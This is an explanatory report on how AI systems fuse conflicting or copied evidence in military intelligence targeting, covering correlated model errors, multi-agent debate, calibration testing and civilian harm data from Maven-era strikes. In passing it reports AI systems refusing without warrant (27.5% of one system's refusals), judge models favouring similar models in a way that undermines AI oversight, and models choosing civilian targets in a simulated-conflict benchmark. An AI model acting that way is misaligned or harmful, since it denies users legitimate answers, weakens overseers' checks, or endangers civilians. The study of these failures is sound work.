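The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Models can often find a disagreement when asked to look for one. In Naphade's tests, they noticed a conflict between documents at least 89.8% of the time and put documents on the correct side at least 76.2% of the time. A list of disagreements could therefore help a reader who then checks the originals, though it might put up to a quarter of the documents on the wrong side.

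It is less clear whether making such a list improves the model's own answer. When EvidentialRAG ran without the step that chooses between answering, describing the conflict and declining, the share of its answers with an unsupported claim rose from 34.8% to 54.1%. The comparison removes all three options at once, so the step's benefit could come mostly from declining. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help in Naphade's tests, where it moved the average probability by less than one percentage point.

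General warnings have a modest effect at best. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to complete exam questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient and advised caution. They conclude that the notes made no meaningful difference, and average stated confidence fell only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90 for GPT-4o. But confident errors fell from 18% to 13% for GPT-4o and from 25% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini, which a user might well notice. The questions were the same and accuracy changed little, so a calibrated model had no reason to become less confident. GPT-5 was already close to calibrated, with a stated confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.83 before any warning.

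Abstention, declining to give a verdict when the evidence does not support one, works only if the model uses it in the right cases. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their test with two contradictory tables. This was the correct choice when no sources were attached, because nothing favoured either table. Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59%, but OLMo-2 32B, a model of the same size, gave it 0.2%, so offering the option is not enough for some models.

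EvidentialRAG uses a threshold to decide whether to answer and does better, but 27.5% of its refusals were unwarranted. It also gave a definite answer in about 32% of the cases that called for a refusal. In a targeting system these two errors have different consequences, and adjusting a single threshold to reduce one increases the other.

### From exam questions to intelligence reports

None of these experiments used intelligence reports. Naphade notes that the contested questions allowed only yes or no answers, and that the documents were English web text without sources, dates or credibility ratings. In an intelligence file, such a detail may be decisive, like the age of the database entry for the school in Minab. These details might help a model, or it might give too much weight to an official-looking label.

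The effects of copying and order are the most likely to carry over to intelligence files, because any report enters a model as text in some sequence. These files also contain plenty of repetition, such as the almost 100 reports from Curveball. The way models rank sources could make this worse. A Pentagon office distributed Curveball's reports, so a model that saw the office's name on each one might give an unverified informant the weight of a government body. This is an inference from results with fictional newspapers and agencies, but it would be easy to test.

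The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Most of the models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and even the largest commercial ones in these studies are no longer current. GPT-5's results on complete exam questions suggest that calibration can improve a good deal from one model to the next, while its 19% refusal rate suggests that missing evidence remains a problem for longer. Exam questions also have an answer key, which an analyst asking about a building usually lacks. The tests include almost no deliberate deception, which analysts must always consider and which Curveball may have practised. The closest example is the set of marketing texts that Liu and colleagues wrote from a single brief, where the direction of the effect varied between models.

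## Does agreement among several AI models count as confirmation?

Agreement among several AI models is usually some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models would be. Suppose five models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 94% of the time. If they always err together, it is right 80% of the time, the same as one model alone. Real panels fall in between, and in several recent tests they did no better than their best member.

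The 94% is the chance that at least three of the five models are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The table also includes a middle case, in which a shared cause makes all five models give the same answer on half the questions, and they answer the rest independently.

| | Independent errors | Shared cause on half of questions | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 94% | 87% | 80% |
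| All five agree | 33% | 66% | 100% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |

Shared errors most reduce the accuracy of unanimous verdicts, which people are most likely to trust. In the middle case, a four-to-one verdict would be right 98% of the time, more often than a unanimous one, because a dissent shows that the shared cause of error was absent.

### Why models from different companies err together

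AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common online can end up in all of them. They also refine their models in similar ways, for instance with human ratings, which may reward the same plausible errors. Companies also train some models partly on text generated by other models, which can pass on errors directly.

Models can also share an error because they read the same documents. If the versions of ChatGPT and Grok now used in Maven had read only the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, both would probably have called it a naval building, even if their makers had trained them very differently.

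It is hard to say how much each cause contributes, because companies publish little about their training data. Outsiders can't always tell even when two models are closely related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

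### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
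| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and independent models would also choose them more often. It is more worrying that agreement on wrong answers rises with accuracy. On HELM, this agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher when both came from the same company.

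Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with similar training methods contributing to it.

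Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Of the 2026 studies, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested the most recent models. Its 67 models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the size of the gap is uncertain. A faulty answer key would also produce this pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. This could also explain part of the 2025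 trend.

Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 4%, so the errors of each pair are independent. All three could still be wrong together on 4% of questions, which would make a unanimous verdict right 92% of the time, or on none, which would make it always right.

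### Asking one model many times

Sampling the same model repeatedly averages out the randomness in how it generates text, but it can't remove an error the model learned. The samples therefore don't independently confirm one another.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants on a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

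Self-agreement was still a weak sign of being right for every model tested. But the most consistent model was not the most accurate, so a system that used consistency as its measure of confidence would have ranked a less accurate model highest. These models are now old, but a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, gave similar results.

### Asking a panel of different models

A panel can do better than repeated sampling because different models make at least some different errors. Kohli (2026) measured this advantage in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer.

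The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when any judge disagreed. Agreement was therefore informative, but agreement among nine independent judges would have made a verdict nearly certain.

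The table compares majority votes with the best single model in Kohli's three language tests and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

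When models answered the law questions wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

Comparing the panel with the best model slightly understates the benefit of voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has graded the answers. In Kohli's first test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges added just 0.2 points.

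People's errors seem to be more independent than the models' errors. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the right answer was defined as the majority view among people, so whenever the models agreed with each other but not with that majority, their answer counted as a shared error.

Forecasts show a similar difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier work that puts the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event causes errors in all the forecasts at once.

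Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r:

chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is 0.04 + 0.16r. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read the models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At those values, pairing models from different families instead of the same one would lower the chance of a shared mistake only from 9.8% to 8.2%, compared with 4% if errors were independent. In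 their data, the rate of shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

### Letting models read each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, several models (or copies of one) answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Their final answers are no longer independent. If B adopts A's answer, and A then becomes more confident because B agrees, A's original answer is being counted twice, which is the same problem that arose when the vehicles kept exchanging position estimates.

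*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of having them debate. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, and the paper compared a simple vote on their initial answers with several forms of debate.

| Model | One agent | Vote before discussion | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
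| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Debate did better than a single agent, but voting without discussion did better still. Choi and colleagues offer a proof of why discussion may add nothing, which treats each agent's belief as a running tally. Suppose an agent's tally is 4 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, a belief of 0.8. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, four are right, so the tally becomes 8 to 2 and the belief is still 0.8. A particular debate can raise or lower the belief, but the average doesn't change. As the tally grows, each new answer changes the belief less, even though the agent has not become more accurate.

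The proof assumes identical agents that only count answers. Agents that check each other's reasoning could do better, and so could agents that give more weight to confident answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a 2026 paper, proves that weighting answers by confidence improves the average belief if more confident answers are right more often.

That condition barely held in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), where three copies of GPT-5.5 with different roles read the same evidence and debated whether it supported a claim. Agents stating 60–70% confidence were right 63% of the time, while those stating 90% or more were right about 58% of the time. The second round of arguments mostly repeated the first. Depending on the test, accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above that of a single GPT-5 mini to 4.4 points below it, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of debate because the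 models differ.

Discussion among models can also make their stated confidence less informative. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had teams of open-weight models discuss thousands of questions. Average stated confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93 out of 100, in discussions that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points, to 89, in those that ended with a wrong one. Subtracting the increases gives starting averages of about 88 and 79, so the gap that could have warned a user of a wrong answer shrank from about 9 points to 4.

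Models arguing opposite sides also became more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between ten models, which privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 73% to 83%, although it should be 50% because the two sides' chances add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. Even when models debated a copy of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose to 57%. Confidence in winning an argument is different from confidence that a factual answer is true, but these results show that hearing the other side does not reliably make a model more cautious.

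Disagreement among models is a useful warning, but it can also disappear during debate. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined 1,963 questions on which agents initially disagreed. After three rounds, the agents unanimously supported a wrong answer on 469 of them, or 24%. Someone who saw only the final answers would not have known that the agents had ever disagreed.

### What helps, and what it costs

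Giving agents more evidence helps more than adding agents. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents, the failure rate on questions that required linking several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Giving each agent separate evidence is the most direct way to stop a single bad document from misleading all of them, though these results don't show that it makes their errors independent. It also requires more searching, someone has to check the documents' provenance, and each model may lack context that another has.

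Recording each model's answer before any discussion takes much less computation than a debate and preserves the original split. The models can still debate afterwards if a correction seems possible, though often they don't need to. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate among ten copies of a small model with having each copy review its own answer alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens for equal or lower accuracy. In one configuration, copies adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time.

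Counting one vote per model family is also easy, but it helps only in some panels. Suppose a panel has five models, each right 80% of the time. Three are near-copies that always agree, and the other two are independent. The three copies decide every vote, so the panel is also right 80% of the time. Giving the copies one shared vote raises this to about 90%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) explains that the method works best when families are unequal in size and none of them is usually wrong. Kohli's panel was already fairly balanced, and keeping only the best judge from each family slightly lowered its effective number of votes.

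Measuring how often models err together shows how much weight their agreement deserves, but it requires questions that resemble the real task and have known answers. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 questions. Estimating how often the whole panel fails together takes many more, because such failures are rare. Chen's 17 shared failures in 330 problems are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 8%. The measurement also needs to be repeated whenever a company replaces one of the models.

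Two methods can detect shared errors without an answer key. One, from Gorbett and colleagues, presents a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. In tests of the models' answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

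In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well different models' responses to unrelated prompts compress together, since shared patterns make text easier to compress. They used this measure to choose varied panels of five from 38 models. Under majority vote, these panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability.

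## How can a fusion system's confidence be tested before anyone relies on it?

Testers can check a system's stated confidence against cases with known answers. They can also change the evidence in ways whose correct effect on confidence is known, and check whether the system responds correctly. A system can look perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident whenever its sources conflict, so the overall calibration figure is not enough. Testing is harder in intelligence work because the true answers are often secret, late or missing.

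### Perfect on average

Suppose a system assigns 0.90 confidence to each of 1,000 cases and is right on 900 of them. Its expected calibration error is zero. The table splits these cases by whether the sources agreed, then splits those where they agreed by whether the sources were independent.

| Cases | Number | Right | Stated confidence of 0.90 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | correct |
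| Sources conflict | 200 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| Sources agree | 800 | 95% | 5 points too low |
| Sources agree and are independent | 600 | 99% | 9 points too low |
| Sources agree but share an origin | 200 | 83% | 7 points too high |

The errors cancel only in these proportions, as with the earlier mix of copied and independent reports. More conflicts would make the system overconfident overall.

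Testers should measure calibration at each level of conflict and dependence. They can measure conflict simply by the share of sources that oppose the verdict, and dependence by the number of distinct origins behind the sources. Testers have to work out both from the documents, because a system that misses a conflict would file the case under agreement, where its mistake would be harder to see. Testers should also decide how to group the cases before looking at the results, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find a group that looks poorly calibrated by chance.

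Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. These opposite errors partly cancel in the average, which therefore understates how overconfident the models are on hard tasks.

Recalibration can lower calibration error without making a model's confidence much more useful. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and then applied standard corrections to their confidence. Calibration error often fell from above 0.4 to below 0.03. But most of the corrections did this by moving every confidence value close to the overall success rate, so the values no longer separated good answers from bad ones. The researchers prefer a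 method that preserves these differences, although its Brier scores in their results are worse (0.220 against 0.170 for one model).

No correction of this kind could help the system in the table, because it states 0.90 every time.

### Changes with a known effect

Testers can also alter the evidence for a single case and check whether confidence moves as it should. They don't need to know what the building is really used for, because the test compares two answers from the same system. The table gives the correct responses for the building example, assuming even prior odds and independent sources that are each right 80% of the time.

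| Change to the evidence | Correct response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a paraphrased copy of a report | No change | Stays at 0.80; double counting gives 0.94 |
| Reveal that three agreeing reports share one origin | Confidence falls | 0.985 to 0.80 |
| Replace five supporting reports with opposing ones, one at a time | Confidence falls at every step | 0.999, 0.985, 0.80, 0.20, 0.015, 0.001 |
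| Remove one of three supporting reports | Confidence falls by that report's weight | 0.985 to 0.94 |
| Age a record | Confidence moves towards the prior | 0.80 to 0.65 if there is a one-in-four chance that the use has changed |
| Reorder the documents | No change | Stays at 0.985 |
| Add one false report against three true ones | Confidence moves only as far as the source's record justifies | 0.985 to 0.94 |

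The false report is the hardest of these to score. The system isn't told that the report is false, so its confidence should shift somewhat, but less for a report from an unknown account than for one from a source with a good record. The system fails if one unverified report overturns several sound ones. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) measures such shifts with 4,800 cases that pair a claim with deceptive evidence. Models rate their belief in the claim from 1 to 5, because a true-or-false verdict would hide a partial shift. Raters judged the evidence credible in 89.5% of cases, so this test is harder than one that uses obvious hoaxes.

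*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests whether a system's estimates stay stable under paraphrase and when evidence is moved within the prompt. A system that ignored its evidence would pass those tests, so the paper also tests whether the estimates respond when evidence is removed or contradicted. The estimates stayed mostly stable under ordinary paraphrases, became clearly less accurate when the researchers removed relevant evidence, and shifted in response to contradictory evidence. They also shifted with the position of the evidence in the prompt, which should not have affected them.

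A test that expects "no change" in confidence also needs a tolerance, because a model's stated confidence varies with the wording of the question. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the same fixed answers using differently worded prompts that meant the same thing. The ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a 0.8 threshold as a result. If adding a copied report moves confidence by 0.05, the change might therefore come from the wording rather than the copying. Liu and colleagues dealt with this in their tests of copied records by defining in advance how small a change they would treat as negligible.

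### Recognising a shared origin and allowing for it

Asking a model whether two reports share an origin does not test whether it will discount them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) showed this with published clinical trials, which often produce several papers each. One test concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

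When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which paper came from an independent study, it correctly chose ARISE ten times out of ten. But when they asked it in separate sessions to judge the combined evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration five times out of five. A tester who had asked only the first question would have passed the model. It made the same mistake on all three original topics. On two later topics, an instruction to group the papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none. Five topics is a small sample, and repeating a question shows only how stable the answer is.

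Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the correct probability for every case is known exactly. Two sources each give three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers vary the correlation between the errors in one source's reports. If one source's three reports agree and the starting odds are even, the correct confidence is 86% at a correlation of 0, 74% at 0.3, 69% at 0.6 and 65% at 1. A system that only deletes copies can't get the cases at 0.3 and 0.6 right, because partly dependent reports still add some evidence.

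When the prompt stated these parameters, the best current models were almost always within 0.001 of the correct probability: Claude Opus 5.5 in 2,974 of 2,976 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. At a correlation of 1, it counted three reports as 2.9 independent ones when they should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna, also a smaller model, mostly stayed near the starting probability. Both smaller models ran without extended reasoning, which may explain much of the gap.

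They then tried a common remedy, telling each model to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how this changed the average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Model | Reports independent | Reports fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.044 worse | No change |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.044 worse | No change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.030 worse | 0.030 better |
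| GPT-6 Luna | 0.014 better | 0.003 better (possibly chance) |

Testers need to check a model's answers with and without a rule against double counting, because obeying the rule doesn't guarantee better answers. Opus and Sol followed the rule perfectly but got worse because it told them to discard good evidence. Luna improved, even though it gave the answer the rule prescribes in only 165 of 744 cases with independent reports. This comparison takes 5,952 requests for one model. The researchers' full set of 14,400 requests cost between $0.43 and $80 per model.

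An intelligence file will not include the correlation between its sources. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of numbers, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched all 998 when given numbers. That tolerance is very strict, and many of the misses may have been small. But the near-perfect scores mainly show that these models can do the calculation once somebody has given them the correlation, which is harder to estimate than to use.

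### A score from target tracking

Engineers who build trackers have a standard test for overconfidence, the normalised estimation error squared. It compares the actual error with the stated uncertainty:

score = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

Here e is the difference between the estimate and the true value, and P is the stated covariance matrix. In one dimension, the score is the squared error divided by the stated variance. For a calibrated tracker, the score's average equals the number of quantities being tracked. Many engineers divide the score by that number, as *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) does, so that the target is always 1 and a higher average means overconfidence.

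For the two trackers that missed the same braking (r = 0.8), naive fusion gives a stated variance of 0.5 when the true variance is 0.9, so its score is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 instead of 1. Covariance intersection gives a stated variance of 1 and scores 0.9. The tutorial *State Estimation* (2026) points out that fusing an estimate with an exact copy of itself halves the stated variance but leaves the error unchanged. The score is then 2, and fusing ten identical estimates as if they were independent would give a score of 10.

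The score also detects a bias that every source shares. If both trackers have an unnoticed offset of 3, covariance intersection scores (0.9 + 9)/1, or 9.9. Calculating this score requires the true position. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) explains that engineers who don't know the true position must use a related score, which compares each new reading with the tracker's prediction. That score can miss a shared offset because the offset moves the readings and the prediction together.

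The average varies by chance, especially over few runs. With Gaussian errors, a calibrated one-dimensional tracker will average between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of ten-run tests, so a score of 1.8 would be weak evidence of miscalibration. With 100 runs, the range narrows to 0.74 to 1.30. If a tracker's true score is 1.8, about 35 independent runs give an 80% chance of detecting the miscalibration.

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an average of 23.29 for a simulated drone tracker, against a target of 4, and advises against using the tracker's stated uncertainty in any later fusion. In another drone simulation, *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026), a better model of the drone's motion lowered the average from 3.86 to 1.11, against a target of 1. The estimates' accuracy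 did not clearly change, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the improvement.

The same ratio works for yes-or-no verdicts. The squared error of a stated probability p should average p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a confidence of 0.90. In the table of 1,000 cases, the squared error averages 0.05 where the sources agree and 0.25 where they conflict, so the ratios are 0.56 and 2.8. The ratio for all 1,000 cases is exactly 1, so this test, like the calibration error, needs to be split by conflict and dependence.

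### How many cases are enough

The number of test cases depends mostly on how small an error the tester needs to find. Suppose the system states a confidence of p but is really right at a lower rate, q. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly failing a calibrated system and an 80% chance of catching this overconfident one. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is:

n = [ 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)) ]² / (p − q)²

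| Stated confidence | Actual rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 240 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 2,400 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic; the exact figure for the second row is 52. Even the small gaps in the third, fourth and fifth rows can matter a great deal, because a system that is right 97% of the time when it states 99% confidence makes three times as many mistakes as its users expect.

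These numbers are for a single group. Twenty conflicts are enough to expose the 20-point error in the earlier example, but a random sample would need about 100 cases to include 20 conflicts, so testers can save effort by choosing conflicts deliberately. Three levels of conflict and three of dependence make nine groups. Testing 45 cases in each group takes 405 cases, and those cover only one level of confidence. Testing the nine groups separately also gives a calibrated system a 37% chance of failing at least one test, unless the tester requires stronger evidence before failing the system on any of them.

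The test cases must also be independent. Suppose 240 test buildings come in groups of ten that rely on the same satellite image, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 240 buildings are then equivalent to about 44 independent cases, by the formula for the effective number of sources. Repeated answers to one question count as a single case.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because one in five overconfident systems will pass. A tester needs about 300 cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

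### Where the right answers come from

Most of these tests assume that someone eventually learns the truth. For military strikes this can take years, and a test scored on the first official account can use wrong answers. After an April 2018 strike near the Somali town of El Buur, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, reports that in August 2026 the US accepted responsibility for killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes on Yemen the year before (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

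The strike with the clearest public link to AI followed a similar course. US aircraft hit targets in Iraq in February 2024, and Central Command's technology chief said Maven had helped identify them. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military acknowledged two probable civilian deaths late that year and confirmed one in July 2025. Airwars identified the dead man as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

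Testers sometimes have no agreed label to check a system's confidence against, because what it detected is still in dispute. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander had it attacked. The survivor says that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

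Secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing which cases a test should count. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is still classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Officials with access could run the tests, but outsiders couldn't check the results.

Testing can also miss overconfidence because militaries tend to verify only the targets they strike. Suppose software labels 1,000 buildings as military with 0.95 confidence, and 850 of them are. Human reviewers remove 100 of the 150 mistakes before any strike. Of the 900 buildings struck, 850 are military, or 94%. A tester who looked only at those would conclude that the software was calibrated, although its confidence is ten points too high. If the reviewers then checked less carefully because the software had passed, more of the mislabelled buildings would be struck. The tester would also learn nothing about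 military buildings that the software had labelled civilian.

A better sample would include randomly chosen candidates, whether or not anyone struck them. Someone would have to identify each building from evidence the system had not used. At Minab, a check against the target database would have identified the school as part of a naval base.

Simulated cases avoid most of this, since the tester decides what is true and how far the sources conflict. The tester can also include rare situations as often as the sample sizes require. But the simulator may share the system's assumptions. If the simulator generates every report independently, testing will never reveal double counting. Having a separate team write the cases would help, as would basing them on faults that have occurred, such as an outdated address in several databases or a fabricator whose reports arrive by two routes.

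### Somalia before and after Maven

Field results seem to be the most direct test, and Somalia offers a rare comparison. Airwars had already been recording alleged US strikes there for years when Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. The table gives Airwars' counts, which Shabibi published and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises. The last row is calculated from them.

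| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also went up, but with so few strikes in the first period, a difference of that size would arise by chance fairly often (p ≈ 0.3).

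Even a clear difference would not isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the rule that commanders there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Maven may also have increased the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

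Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm, but the figures can't show that it increased harm either. They also measure fusion poorly, because a strike can kill people nearby even when the target was correctly identified, or kill nobody when it hits the wrong building. Testing Maven's confidence would require its confidence figure for each target, the evidence it had at the time, and a record of which strikes used Maven. If the military had introduced Maven at some bases before others, in random order, comparing the bases could have separated its effect from that of the change in rules.

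The death counts are disputed. In early 2020, Africa Command accepted only two deaths in more than a decade of operations, both at El Buur. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' figure was up to 6,800% higher, or nearly 140. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, writes that the command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

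### What public tests and official guidance cover

None of the recent public benchmarks closest to this problem combines realistic intelligence reports, known origins and a score for confidence. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) has the closest material, with 5,525 questions on 415 geopolitical and intelligence reports. It tests whether a model can find and use what a report contains, so a model that accurately repeated a fabricated report would be marked correct.

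ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, do score confidence. They asked 15 leading models 200 private multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Some models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a guesser who knows that it is guessing. One of the four categories consists of questions nobody could answer, which is a useful check on abstention. The others are spatial reasoning, precise mathematics and word lookup, so the benchmark has no category for conflicting documents. It also averages only 50 questions per category, about enough to detect a ten-point error if a model stated 0.95 on every one of them.

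*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how AI models choose targets in simulated conflicts. Every model chose some civilian targets, from an average of 0.90 per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for Llama 3.1. Newer models may behave differently. The benchmark's four measures cover the choice of civilian and dual-use targets and the casualties a model tolerates. They don't test whether a model would recognise a school, for example, from an outdated record and a recent photograph.

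| Test | What it measures | What a fusion test would add |
|---|---|---|
| *GeopoliticalQA* | Answers based on intelligence-type reports | Whether the reports deserve belief |
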